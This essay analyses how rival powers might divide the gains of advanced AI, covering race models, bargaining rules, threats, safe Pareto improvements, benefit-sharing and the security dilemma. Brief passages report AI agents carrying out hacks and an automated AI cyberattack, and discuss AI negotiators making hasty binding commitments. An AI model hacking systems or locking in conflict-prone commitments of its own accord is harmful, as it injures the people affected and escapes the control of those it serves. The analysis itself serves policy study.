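How badly the loser fares also matters. If the loser ended up with 100 units, ten times what it holds today, even a leader with logarithmic utility would reject an even split if its chance of winning were above 85%.

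The model also assumes that somebody wins. One reader, replying to a summary of Forethought's paper *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, objected that if the United States and China can cooperate at all, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad agreement on how to make it safe. Another wanted them to build a single system together.

The danger of racing could make a deal much more attractive. Suppose that racing carries some risk of leaving both powers with 1 unit, and that an agreement would remove that risk. With logarithmic utility, even a leader certain to beat its rival should accept half of the total if the risk is above 7.5%. But an agreement to divide the proceeds does not by itself slow anyone down. If both powers kept building at the same speed, they would face the same danger with or without the deal, so the danger would give neither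 of them a reason to sign.

### When both sides expect to win

The calculations so far assume that both powers agree on the odds. If each makes its own estimate, their estimates of their own chances of winning can add up to more than 100%. When both are more than about 92.5% sure of winning, each wants more than 5,000 of the 10,000 units, so no division can satisfy both. If one is 99% sure, they can agree only if the other puts its own chance below about 74%.

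Political scientists call this *mutual optimism*, and many regard it as a cause of war. In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100. If each is certain of winning a war, fighting is worth $80 to each of them, and no division gives both that much. Fearon's real case is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at about even. Russia refused to make any real compromise over Korea and Manchuria, and Japan attacked.

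Forethought's model would have predicted a bargain. If Russia had put its chance of winning at 95%, the two countries' certainty equivalents would have totaled only about 6,410 of the 10,000 units. But Russia was not risking ruin in Asia, so the logarithm probably exaggerates its fear of losing. If both countries had valued every dollar equally and faced Fearon's $20 cost of fighting, Russia would have wanted $75 and Japan $30, a total of $105 when only $100 was available. Rivals that expect to survive a defeat can therefore fail to agree even when they are much less than 92.5% confident of winning.

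Fearon argues that fully rational states with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a disagreement must come from something only one of them knows. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Telling the Russians would not have helped, because they would have expected Japan to exaggerate. States also hide their strengths so that an enemy can't prepare for them.

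AI programmes may be especially hard to compare. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to them and points out that satellites can reveal a rival's data centres but not the algorithms inside them. Developers may also keep their most capable models for internal use. Each government could then know how capable its own best system is but have to guess at the other's. Spies inside the rival's leading project would reduce this uncertainty.

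Theorists disagree about whether mutual optimism can lead rational states to war. Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that it can't if war requires both sides to prefer it to a settlement, because each state should take the other's willingness to fight as a sign that it has been too optimistic itself. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Cause of War*, reply that this result rests on two implausible assumptions, and that war becomes possible if either is relaxed and the states are optimistic enough. The condition that both sides must prefer war seems a poor fit for an AI race, since one power can keep racing whether or not the other wants to.

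Real officials may also be less careful than the states in these models. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chance that various statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, so they were more prone to believe false statements than to reject true ones. An official who is asked only whether his own side will win may therefore overestimate its chances.

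These were quick answers to a survey, and no Chinese officials took part. Careful analysis may be less overconfident. The same article cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found them underconfident. Still, the survey suggests that a threshold of 92.5% is easier to reach than it sounds, because officials often feel that sure on weak evidence. Encouragingly, two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence.

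Sharing information could correct both sides' estimates, but it could also remove the uncertainty that makes insurance possible. If two powers that were each 95% sure of winning opened their programmes to inspection and found that they were equally likely to win, the surplus would be 9,800 units. If they found that one was 99% likely to win, the surplus would be only 879.

Overconfident powers could still agree to a smaller promise, in which the winner gives the loser a tenth of the 10,000 units. Forethought does not propose this, but its model can be used to estimate what the promise would be worth. For a power that is 95% sure of winning, the promise raises the value of the race from 6,310 units to about 8,060. At even odds, it raises the value from 100 units to about 3,000. Both powers could be up to 98% sure of winning and still want the promise. Each expects to be the one giving up units,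 but a winner would be only slightly worse off with a tenth less, while 1,000 units would save a loser from ruin. The promise would not remove the race or its dangers, and the loser would have to trust an all-powerful winner to keep it.

### Deals between individuals

Individuals can insure each other against a different uncertainty, the size of the total. Forethought imagines that governments might or might not one day auction rights to sunlight or to other stars, which would make some people enormously rich.

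Its numerical example again uses the names Annie and Bob, this time for two people who differ only in their attitude to risk. Each will have 100 units if the total is large and 10 if it is small, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Annie values every unit equally, so her prospects are worth 55 units to her. Bob has logarithmic utility, so the same prospects are worth only 31.6 units to him. Bob agrees to pay Annie 30 units if the total is large, and she agrees to pay him 8 if it is small.

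| | Large total | Small total | Value before the outcome is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annie without the deal | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Annie with the deal | 130 | 2 | 66 |
| Bob without the deal | 100 | 10 | 31.6 |
| Bob with the deal | 70 | 18 | 35.5 |

Other deals would depend on moral discoveries. In another of Forethought's examples, Ava thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain moral theory is correct, in which case resources could do 100 times as much good. Ben values resources equally either way. Each has 50 units, and Ben agrees to give Ava all of his if the theory proves correct, in return for 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ben can expect to end up with slightly more resources, and Ava can expect to do nearly twice as much good. Forethought suggests they could ask an advanced AI system, chosen beforehand, to decide which of them was right.

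### Committing too early

Forethought mainly worries that people may sign these deals before they understand what they are giving up. A person might sell a claim to future resources because she can't imagine needing more than she has now, and later think of many things she could have done with them. Societies don't let children take on debts or sign long-term employment contracts for similar reasons. The mistake could also be permanent, because people may be unable to earn back what they gave up if AI has replaced most labour.

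Better-informed buyers could take advantage of this. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher representing a share of national wealth. In Forethought's account, most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

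The Moscow Times' *Poll Points to Apathy on Voucher* reports a survey of 1,201 Russians shortly before the vouchers expired. Only 30% had sold theirs, while 46% had invested them in companies or investment funds, 12% had given them away, and 12% said they would do nothing with them.

Vouchers were cheap. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) calculated that auction prices up to mid-1993 valued all of Russian industry at about $5 billion, or $10 billion at most. American manufacturers had a market value of about $100,000 per employee, and Russian ones about $100. Boycko and colleagues thought that poor equipment and low productivity could explain only a small part of this thousandfold difference. They also didn't think the reason was that Russians were too poor to pay more, because foreigners were free to bid too.

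They concluded that buyers expected workers, managers and the state to take nearly all of the companies' value before outside shareholders received any. When President Yeltsin defeated the parliament in October 1993 and property seemed safer, the price of a voucher doubled to more than $20. A Russian who had sold a voucher for less than $10 may therefore have understood what a share was worth to someone who had no power to defend it.

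Insiders also had other routes to ownership. In 78% of the companies in Boycko and colleagues' data, workers chose a form of privatisation that gave them and their managers voting control. *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* examines a later scheme in which a few well-connected businessmen bought stakes in major companies. It finds that the scheme explains only a small part of Russia's growing inequality, and that Soviet-era industrial managers gained the most. Teaching citizens about shares would have done little to prevent this. A claim on future AI wealth could likewise sell for very little if its holders doubted that anyone would honour it.

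Forethought proposes several safeguards, including a test that people would have to pass before signing to show that they understood the deal, and a rule for cancelling deals that were plainly unwise given what the parties could have known at the time. Courts already release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake, and Forethought would extend this to serious errors of judgment. But such errors are hard to tell from ordinary regret. Whoever ends up paying will have a strong incentive to claim that they misunderstood the deal, and a deal provides less insurance if it is easier to cancel.

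A cap on how much each person could promise, perhaps 10% of their eventual claim, would limit the damage from a bad decision, but it would reduce the gains from some deals much more than others. The two powers would still get much of the benefit of insurance by promising one-tenth. Annie, however, could promise Bob only 1 of her 10 units if the total turned out small. Suppose Bob promised her 5 units in return if the total turned out large. The value of her prospects would then rise to only 57 units and the value of his to about 32.3, so they would lose most of the gain from their original deal.

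Time limits are another option, especially for states. A first agreement could cover only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again before it ended. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would prove. But Forethought notes that a power that had pulled ahead by the review would demand better terms. As the agreement neared its end, both sides might race to strengthen their positions, and it could collapse early. The agreement would protect the eventual loser only if it lasted until neither side could still win the race outright, and nobody can say in advance how long that will take.

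## How the shares would be settled

Rivals who agree to share the gains may still disagree about how to divide them. In an evenly matched race for 10,000 units, a deal could give one power anywhere from 200 to 9,800 units and still be a Pareto improvement on racing. Within that range, every unit one power gains comes from the other, so both have a strong reason to push for a larger share even when they both want a deal.

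### Two rules for dividing the gains

The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for such cases in 1950. Let u₁ and u₂ be the values that two parties get from a deal, and d₁ and d₂ the values they get at the disagreement point. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the division that maximises the product of their gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions. It never picks a division if another would be better for both parties. It treats parties in identical positions identically. It gives the same answer whatever scale each party uses to measure value. And its answer stays the same if the parties lose options they would not have chosen.

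Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the last condition in 1975. They thought that a party should never end up worse off because its options have improved, which can happen under Nash's rule. Let m₁ be the most that the first party could get while the second still received d₂, and define m₂ in the same way for the second. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* is the best division at which both parties get the same fraction of their greatest possible gain:

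(u₁ − d₁) / (m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (m₂ − d₂)

Suppose one of the two powers has a 90% chance of winning. On Forethought's logarithmic scale, the race is then worth 3.6 to the leader and 0.4 to its rival. The table compares the two rules with an equal split of the surplus.

| Rule | Leader's units | Rival's units |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split of the surplus, counted in units | 6,989 | 3,011 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 8,489 | 1,511 |
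| Nash | 8,847 | 1,153 |

Nash's rule gives the leader about 88%, because the leader has little to gain from any deal. Moving from the first row to the last raises the leader's gain in value by 42%, from 0.24 to 0.35, and lowers the rival's by only 14%, from 3.08 to 2.66. The product of the two gains, which Nash's rule maximizes, therefore rises. Both rules give the rival worse terms because it needs an agreement much more than the leader does.

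Both powers are still far better off than today, when each holds 10 units, and both prefer the deal to the race. But the leader ends up with nearly eight times as much as its rival, though they started out equal. Under Nash's rule, the leader's share stays close to its chance of winning. It is 78% when the chance is 80%, and 94% when the chance is 95%. A deal can therefore benefit everyone and still turn a lead in the race into a lasting inequality of wealth.

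The prospect of such a deal could also intensify the race before anyone signs. If the leader raised its chance of winning from 80% to 90%, it would gain about 1,000 units, a hundred times what it owns now. If both powers spend heavily on improving their odds and neither gains on the other, they will have wasted the money and will sign the same deal they would have signed without spending it.

### Demands that add up to more than the whole

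The powers don't have to follow either rule. A power can instead announce a demand and make it hard for itself to back down, for example by staking its leader's reputation on it. Suppose the odds are even and the powers would otherwise take 5,000 units each. If one power commits to 70%, the other does best to accept the remaining 3,000 units, since racing is worth only 100 units to it. If both commit to 70%, their demands add up to 14,000 units, so no deal is possible and they race.

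With logarithmic utility, committing to a large demand raises a power's value from 3.70 to 3.85 if the other power gives way, but lowers it from 3.48 to 2 if the other has committed too. Committing is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the other has also committed is below about 9%. Fear of losing the race discourages large demands, but two powers that each feel sure the other will give way will both make them. A power that valued every unit equally would not be deterred, because it would rather race for an expected 5,000 units than accept 3,000.

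Powers can make incompatible demands even when they agree about who is likely to win the race, because they may still misjudge how much the other side will concede. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes how this could happen between AI systems that negotiate for their owners. Each system can lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource but needs time to check what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's.

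The power to make binding agreements does not by itself settle how the gains are shared. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use the game of Chicken, in which each player wants to stay on course while the other swerves. The players could agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves, but if each expects the other to swerve anyway, neither will see the coin toss as an improvement. Each also has a reason to pretend to expect this, because it supports a demand for better terms.

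### Threats and the fear of inviting more demands

A power can also raise its share by making failed talks worse for the other side. Suppose again that the odds are even, so the race is worth 100 units to each power. The first power threatens to attack the other's data centres if talks fail. Carrying out the threat would hurt both powers, so failed talks would now be worth 50 units to the first and 1 unit to the second. Under Nash's rule, the threat raises the first power's share from 5,000 units to about 6,300.

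The second power may respond with its own threat. If failed talks would now leave each power with 1 unit instead of 100, the rule again gives each 5,000, so neither gains a larger share and both would lose more if talks failed. Since talks can fail by accident or because the powers make incompatible demands, both are worse off than if neither had made a threat.

Negotiators therefore worry about appearing too willing to concede. A power known to accept anything better than the race invites a demand for 9,899 units. One remedy is to refuse unfair demands just often enough that a rival gains nothing by making them. If a power would refuse a demand for 70% at least 8% of the time, its rival could expect to do no better with that demand than with an even split. For a demand of 90%, the power would have to refuse about 13% of the time.

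This policy avoids most conflicts and still gives the rival no reason to ask for more. But it is hard to carry out. Once the rival has made its demand, refusing means giving up 3,000 units for a race worth 100, and the rival may expect the power to give in. The two sides may also disagree about what is unfair, and so sometimes punish each other for offers made in good faith.

A stricter policy is never to give in to threats. In a comment on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a forum version of DiGiovanni's document, one participant argues that nobody rational would threaten a party that has this policy. The reply is that the threatener may have committed itself earlier, when it expected the other party to have a different policy. The policy therefore deters only threateners who learn of it before committing to a threat.

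### Keeping the bargain and removing the war

Some researchers have looked for ways to make failed bargaining less destructive without first settling who deserves what. Suppose that the stronger of Fearon's two states, which would each pay $20 to fight over $100, has a 70% chance of winning. War is then worth $50 on average to the stronger state and $10 to the weaker one. They could instead hold a lottery for the whole $100 with the same odds. The winner would get $100 rather than $80, and the loser would get nothing rather than losing $20, so each state would be $20 better off whoever won. Neither would have to accept the other's idea of a fair share.

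In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the term *safe Pareto improvement* for a change in how the parties bargain that is certain to leave each of them at least as well off as it would otherwise have been. The parties do not need to predict how the bargaining would have gone.

In one example, two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, want the same desert for its oil. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide what to demand. If both countries send armies, each scores −3. If only one does, it takes the desert and scores 2, while the other scores 0. If both use their armies only to defend their own borders, each scores 1.

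The parliaments don't know what their commissions will do, but they can agree on new instructions. Each commission may send only its country's leader, without an army, and must treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same choices with the same scores as before, so they should make the same decisions. But decisions that would have started a war now lead only to two unarmed leaders making rival claims, and each country actually scores 1.

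This works only under demanding conditions. Each commission must be able to see the other's instructions and be unable to depart from its own. Each parliament must make its instruction conditional on the other's, because a country without an army would score −5 if its rival still had one. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that the commissions ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Human officials might not play them the same way. If they know that a clash is harmless, they may press their demands harder, unless their pay or careers depend on treating it as a disaster.

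The method also cannot replace insurance. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, suppose that the representatives are equally likely to produce scores of 4 and 0 or of 0 and 4. A guaranteed 3 each would be better for both in advance, since each can expect only 2 on average. But it is not a *safe* improvement, because whichever player would have scored 4 would get less. An even split of Forethought's 10,000 units is not safe either, since the eventual winner of the race would have had more without it. A safe Pareto improvement removes waste but leaves each side's bargaining strength unchanged.

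Parties may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt. Aliceland might prefer one in which a clash between the leaders ends with Aliceland peacefully taking the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a country can accept whichever version the other demands, because in many cases every version helps both sides. For example, Bobbesia would still be better off losing the desert than fighting a war over it.

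Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how often such improvements exist by generating 50,000 random two-player games of each of several sizes. Allowing the players to pay each other made safe improvements much more common and more valuable, but also harder to choose among, because the players could then argue over how to divide the gains.

Their paper describes a way for the players to raise money from an outsider. The players sell the outsider a contract in advance and promise always to choose the outcome with the highest total value. When their bargaining would have ended in a crash, they keep only what the crash would have left them and pay the difference to whoever holds the contract. They still face the old payoffs, so they have no reason to bargain differently, and they gain the price of the contract.

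### When parties would agree to a safer method

Even if everyone would gain from a safe improvement, a party may refuse it because it fears the other side will bargain harder once conflict is less harmful. To address this, DiGiovanni proposes *participation independence*, which requires a party to make the same demands it would have made if its counterpart had refused to take part, so that the counterpart gains nothing by staying out.

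Participation independence may not be enough. A party might demand 60% whether or not the other takes part, but it might have demanded only 50% if it had known that the other would refuse. Its demand would then satisfy the condition even though the hope of a less harmful outcome if bargaining failed had raised it. DiGiovanni leaves open whether parties need a stricter condition that rules this out.

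*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines how far such methods can reduce coordination failures when the parties do have beliefs about each other. According to DiGiovanni's later agenda, the paper gives conditions under which each party would choose the same safe improvement for its own reasons. The method guarantees that no party ends up worse off than if it had given in completely to the others' demands. This would prevent a war that both sides consider worse than surrender, but it gives little protection to a party whose rival demands nearly everything.

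The result also depends on strong assumptions: that the parties commit independently, that each can verify how the other's commitment would have responded to different commitments, and that each believes others will not bargain harder against it because it offers a fallback. DiGiovanni now thinks that one of the original algorithms needs reworking, because it offers the fallback unconditionally and so invites exploitation. The fear that concessions invite larger demands is therefore partly justified, even in the theory designed to prevent conflict.

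Safe improvements can also deflect threats. An AI system's designers could give it a *surrogate goal*, a new goal that it cares about slightly more than its owner's real interests. For example, it might treat the destruction of a worthless token as slightly worse than the destruction of a data centre. Someone who wanted to threaten the system would then threaten the token, and nobody would suffer much if they carried out the threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to build such goals into agents based on large language models. DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal may work only if the system has it before making any other bargaining commitments.

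These methods seem better suited to AI negotiators than to governments. A state can publish a treaty, but it can't let its rival inspect how its cabinet would have reacted to a different one, whereas software might allow that. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems would probably use safe improvements by default, but worries that the systems or their developers might first make hasty commitments that rule these improvements out.

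### Sharing one AI system without sharing beliefs

Two powers might also build a single AI system together and bargain over whose interests it serves. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows that if the two disagree about how the world works, having the system maximise a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can leave both worse off than they need be.

In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 each would get from half.

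Critch proves that every Pareto-optimal policy works in this way. At each step, the system must choose the action that maximises

w₁P₁E₁ + w₂P₂E₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights the parties agreed on at the start. P₁ is the probability that the first party's beliefs assigned to everything the system has observed so far, and E₁ is the expected value of the action to that party, judged by its own beliefs. P₂ and E₂ are the same for the second party. If the robot starts with equal weights and sees red, Alice's interests count nine times as much as Bob's. The system therefore shifts weight over time toward the party whose beliefs better predict what it observes. Without this shift, the parties would forgo bets that both wanted to make.

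MIRI, the research institute where Critch worked, suggested that such a policy could make cooperation more attractive than racing. Developers disagree widely about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. As evidence arrived, a shared system could settle these disagreements by giving more weight to whoever had been right.

The gains in the cake example are partly an illusion, because Alice and Bob each expect 27 but can't both be right about the colour. Their bet always produces a total value of 30, while cutting the cake in half would produce 40. The bet is a Pareto improvement judged by each party's own beliefs, but one of them is sure to regret it.

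The loser could also end up with almost nothing. Suppose two powers with logarithmic utility start with equal weights and bet in this way on how to divide 10,000 units, which the system would split in proportion to their current weights. If one power gave an observation a 90% chance and the other gave it 10%, the split after that observation would be 9,000 to 1,000. After four such observations in a row favouring the same power, the other would have about 1.5 units, less than the 10 it holds today. A power that understood this might insist on a guaranteed minimum, even if its own beliefs made that look unnecessary.

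The theorem also doesn't determine the starting weights. Critch points out that a system serving only the first party would be Pareto-optimal too, though no second party would agree to it. The parties must still bargain, and each has a reason to exaggerate how well it could do alone. His proof assumes that they know each other's beliefs and have nothing more to learn from them, which he calls unrealistic when one side has information the other lacks.

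### Shares as a matter of right

Bargaining theory starts from what the parties could get without a deal, so people with nothing to offer or withhold receive nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) start instead from what people have a right to. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, they argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who played no direct part in developing it.

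The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women and babies died in births that the instrument could have made safer. Volvo, by contrast, let other manufacturers use the modern three-point seat belt, which one of its engineers invented in 1959, without paying royalties.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments for a universal claim. The first is that people have human rights to things such as food, health and education, and that technology is often the best available way to secure them. They admit that this argument gives people no further claim once they have what their rights require. It also covers only technologies that matter for those rights.

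The second argument is that people who can do something extraordinarily good at little cost to themselves ought to do it. This duty has no upper limit, but critics may reply that advanced AI costs its developers enormous sums. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost is small relative to the possible benefit, though they concede that some moral theories count the absolute cost instead.

Their third argument concerns luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a rich country, and nobody chooses where to be born. Many people agree that this is unfair, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that fewer think unfairness alone obliges anyone to correct it.

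The fourth argument is that every new technology draws on knowledge built up over centuries and on the work of teachers, miners and taxpayers around the world, who should get something back. This applies less clearly to young children or people on remote islands. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody could trace each person's contribution, so it is most practical to let everyone benefit.

Finally, they argue that the global economy binds people to rules they did not choose and that often work against the poor. Those who profit from the system, or have the power to correct its effects, therefore have a duty to help. This argument depends on the view that principles of justice apply across borders as well as within states.

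None of the five arguments covers every person and every technology, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on all five together. Their conclusion allows people who contribute more to receive more, and rejects only the claim that developers may keep all the benefits. It leaves open how large anyone's share should be and whether people should receive it as money, services or access to the technology.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't discuss bargaining, but their view would change what counts as a concession. A power makes a concession, and can fairly ask for something in return, when it gives up part of what is rightfully its own to win a rival's agreement. But if other people already have a claim to a share, a power that passes it on is giving them what it owes them, and would have no more right to demand political loyalty in exchange than a borrower has to demand favours for repaying a loan.

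That would also change the order of the negotiations. The two powers would first set aside what others have a claim to, then bargain over the rest. When one of them has a 90% chance of winning the race, together they need only about 3,984 of the 10,000 units for both to prefer a deal, so they could give 500 to the rest of the world and still have a large surplus to divide.

The moral argument is much less useful for dividing that surplus. Both powers have contributed to AI and both have poor citizens, so the five arguments give no reason to prefer an even split to one of 60 to 40. The moral argument also can't force a government to hand over a share it owes. The government would lose resources it could have kept, and the people with the best claim to those resources usually have no way to collect them.

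## What can be handed over, and whether that is safe

A government that is willing to share still has to decide what it can safely give away. Resources it hands to a rival might later help the rival attack it. The rival, in turn, worries that a power that keeps the larger share might use it to dominate everyone else. Sharing is workable only if both dangers are absent or small enough to accept. The numerical examples so far leave these dangers out, because they give 5,000 units the same value to their owner whether the neighbour spends its own 5,000 on hospitals or on missiles.

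### What could change hands

GovAI distinguishes three things that states and companies could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns.

The resources that can be handed over include computing power, skilled staff, data and knowledge of training methods. Computing power is especially flexible, since a recipient can use it to train a new model, adapt an existing one or run an application. Governments could pool it, as several countries pool equipment at the particle physics laboratory CERN, or pay for cloud computing in poor countries. But each resource is worth much less without the others. A country with chips also needs engineers, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022.

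Developers can provide access through an app or an *API*, which lets a customer's software send requests to a system that the developer still runs. Some developers also publish a model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run and alter their own copy. GovAI considers subsidies and lower prices for users in poor countries. In January 2025, OpenAI charged $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus worldwide, which came to at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Lower local prices would help, but customers in rich countries could disguise their location to get them too.

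Money suits the widest range of recipients, because they can spend it on needs unrelated to AI. Governments could tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, or set up an international fund. The fund might own shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends, so that payments would grow with the industry and presumably with the disruption it caused. Its founders would have to decide whether to pay equal sums to every state or to every person, and whether to trust national governments with the money.

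### When a benefit becomes power

*Benefit-sharing* gives others some of the gains from AI without giving them control over it, while *power-sharing* gives them some control as well. Where an item falls between the two depends mainly on how easily the recipient could turn it into military or political strength and whether the giver could take it back.

| Item | How easily it turns into power | Whether the giver can take it back | What the recipient gains |
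|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Slowly, through what it buys | Future payments only | Freedom to buy what it needs most |
| Monitored access to a system | With difficulty, while the monitoring works | Yes, at once | Use of the system without the cost of developing it |
| Rented computing power | Fairly easily, if the recipient trains models on it | Yes, but not the models already trained | The means to build or adapt its own systems |
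| Chips | Easily | Future supplies and repairs only | The same, with more independence |
| Model weights | Very easily | No | A full copy of the system, to run and alter |
| Defensive tools | Easily, if they also help an attacker | Future updates only | Protection against hackers or pandemics |
| A veto over development | At once, because a veto is a form of control | Only by breaking the agreement | A say in decisions, however poor it is |

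The forms of AI access that are safest for the giver are often the least dependable for the recipient. A developer can cut off an API in an afternoon, so a country that runs its hospitals through one has to stay on good terms with the developer's government. A country that is given the model weights can rely on them for as long as it has machines to run them, but the giver can do nothing if that country removes the safeguards.

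A large enough benefit can also give its recipient power, even if it looks harmless in smaller amounts, as cash does in a foreign-aid budget. When one side has a 90% chance of winning the race, its rival would get 1,153 units under the Nash bargaining rule, about 115 times what the rival holds today. With that much money, the rival could buy or build most of the other things in the table.

How much power a giver must share depends on what it wants in return. A government might share safety standards in exchange for cheap access to a good model. It would want far more for closing its own AI programme, because it would then depend on others for its defence. GovAI considers a future in which the United States is so far ahead that it offers rivals limited, conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests will survive. Money alone would do little to reassure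 a rival about its security. A veto over dangerous military uses, or defences the rival could run itself, would address that concern more directly.

### Safety between unequal powers

A state that arms only to protect itself can make its neighbours less safe. They can't be sure of its intentions, so they arm too, and the first state feels less secure than before. Scholars of international relations call this the *security dilemma*. The dilemma could spoil a division of AI's gains that both powers thought fair. If one power spent 500 of its 5,000 units on what it regarded as defence, the other would have reason to do the same, and neither would be any safer.

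The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is mildest when defence has the advantage over attack and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fortress is fairly easy to recognise as defensive, because it can't be used to invade a neighbour. AI is often harder to classify. For example, a system that finds flaws in a country's own software so that engineers can repair them can also find flaws in a rival's.

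Drexler is optimistic about the first condition, claiming that defence can be stable between very unequal parties. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* treats this claim as central to the outcomes he hopes for and calls for more study, but gives no argument for it.

A rough calculation shows how much the claim requires. Suppose each power spends the same fraction of its resources on its armed forces, the stronger entirely on attack and the weaker entirely on defence. If resources are split evenly, the defender is safe as long as stopping an attack takes no more resources than mounting one. If the attacker holds 8,847 units and the defender 1,153, stopping an attack must take less than about an eighth of the resources needed to mount it. If the attacker holds 9,995 units and the defender 5, it must take less than about one two-thousandth.

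Growth alone does not relax this requirement, which depends only on the ratio between the two holdings. If both holdings grow a thousandfold, spending on attack can grow as much as spending on defence. Growth would help if adequate defence took a fixed amount of resources, however rich the attacker. Nuclear weapons come close to this today, because a few warheads that can survive a first strike may deter a much richer enemy. But a leader with very advanced AI might learn to intercept those warheads or find the submarines that carry them, and its rival's security would then depend on relative resources again.

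Each power would also need to check what the other was doing without giving away its own secrets. Inspectors can count missiles without learning how to build them, but someone who examines an AI model closely enough may be able to copy it. GovAI describes some partial solutions. Cloud companies could classify customers' jobs to verify that nobody is using shared computing power to train a high-risk model. Chip designers might build adjustable controls into future chips, although this needs much more research. These methods suit a giver that monitors a recipient. Two equal powers would find them harder to accept, because each would have to let the other monitor its data centres, and neither could be sure it had found all of the other's sites.

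Recent evidence from cyber security is more about attack than defence. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, links tighter American controls to growing concern about the use of AI for hacking and designing biological weapons. Johnson also reported that California sued OpenAI over a series of hacks by its AI agents in the summer of 2026. His publication, CyberScoop, carried a statement by Google that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI cyberattack.

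These cases suggest that AI is making attacks easier, but they don't show that attackers will keep the advantage. Defenders can use the same systems to search their own code for flaws before they release it, and they have the source code, which attackers usually lack. But an attacker needs only one flaw, so defenders have to install repairs on every machine. Countries with old equipment and few specialists will probably be slowest to do so. AI could therefore make defence easier for rich countries and leave poor ones more exposed than they are now.

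There is a good case for sharing defensive tools early. GovAI thinks that sharing systems that improve cyber security or detect new pandemics probably carries fewer risks than sharing other things. A giver could reduce the risk further by sharing fixes for security flaws but keeping the tool that found them, which would make recipients safer without making them much better at attacking anyone.

### How much risk a party can accept

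No agreement could completely remove the danger of a later attack, so each party has to decide how much risk to accept. A party can estimate this roughly with Forethought's model of the race, although Forethought does not use the model for this purpose. As before, the race is worth 4p on the logarithmic scale to a party whose chance of winning is p, and a guaranteed 5,000 units are worth 3.70. If there is a risk r that the other side will later overrun the party and leave it with 1 unit, the value of the offer drops to 3.70 × (1 − r). The party should therefore accept the offer only if r is below 1 − 4p / 3.70.

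| Party's chance of winning the race | Highest acceptable risk of being overrun | The same risk spread evenly over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 3% a year |
| 80% | 13% | 0.7% a year |
| 90% | 2.7% | 0.14% a year |

If two powers are equally likely to win the race, either could accept the offer even if it thought the agreement little safer than a coin toss, because racing is just as dangerous. A leader with a 90% chance of winning needs to be more than 97% sure that nobody will overrun it, while its rival could accept the same 5,000 units with up to an 89% risk of being overrun. The leader is therefore both the hardest to persuade and the most in need of protection.

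Increasing the leader's share from 5,000 units to 8,847 would raise its limit only from 2.7% to about 9%. Even an offer of nearly everything could not raise the limit above 10%, which is the leader's chance of losing the race. A negotiator might do better to make the rival's share less dangerous, for example by providing it as food, medicine and monitored access to AI systems instead of chips and weights.

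These limits are generous because they assume logarithmic utility, which implies a strong aversion to ruin. With square-root utility, a power with even odds would accept a risk of at most 29%, and with linear utility it would accept none.

### Misuse and loss of control

The recipient may be trustworthy towards the giver and still misuse what it receives. GovAI warns that governments could use advanced AI for intrusive surveillance, and that states or private groups could use it to develop biological weapons. A pandemic from such a weapon would cross borders and might do the most harm in poor countries, which have less money to respond.

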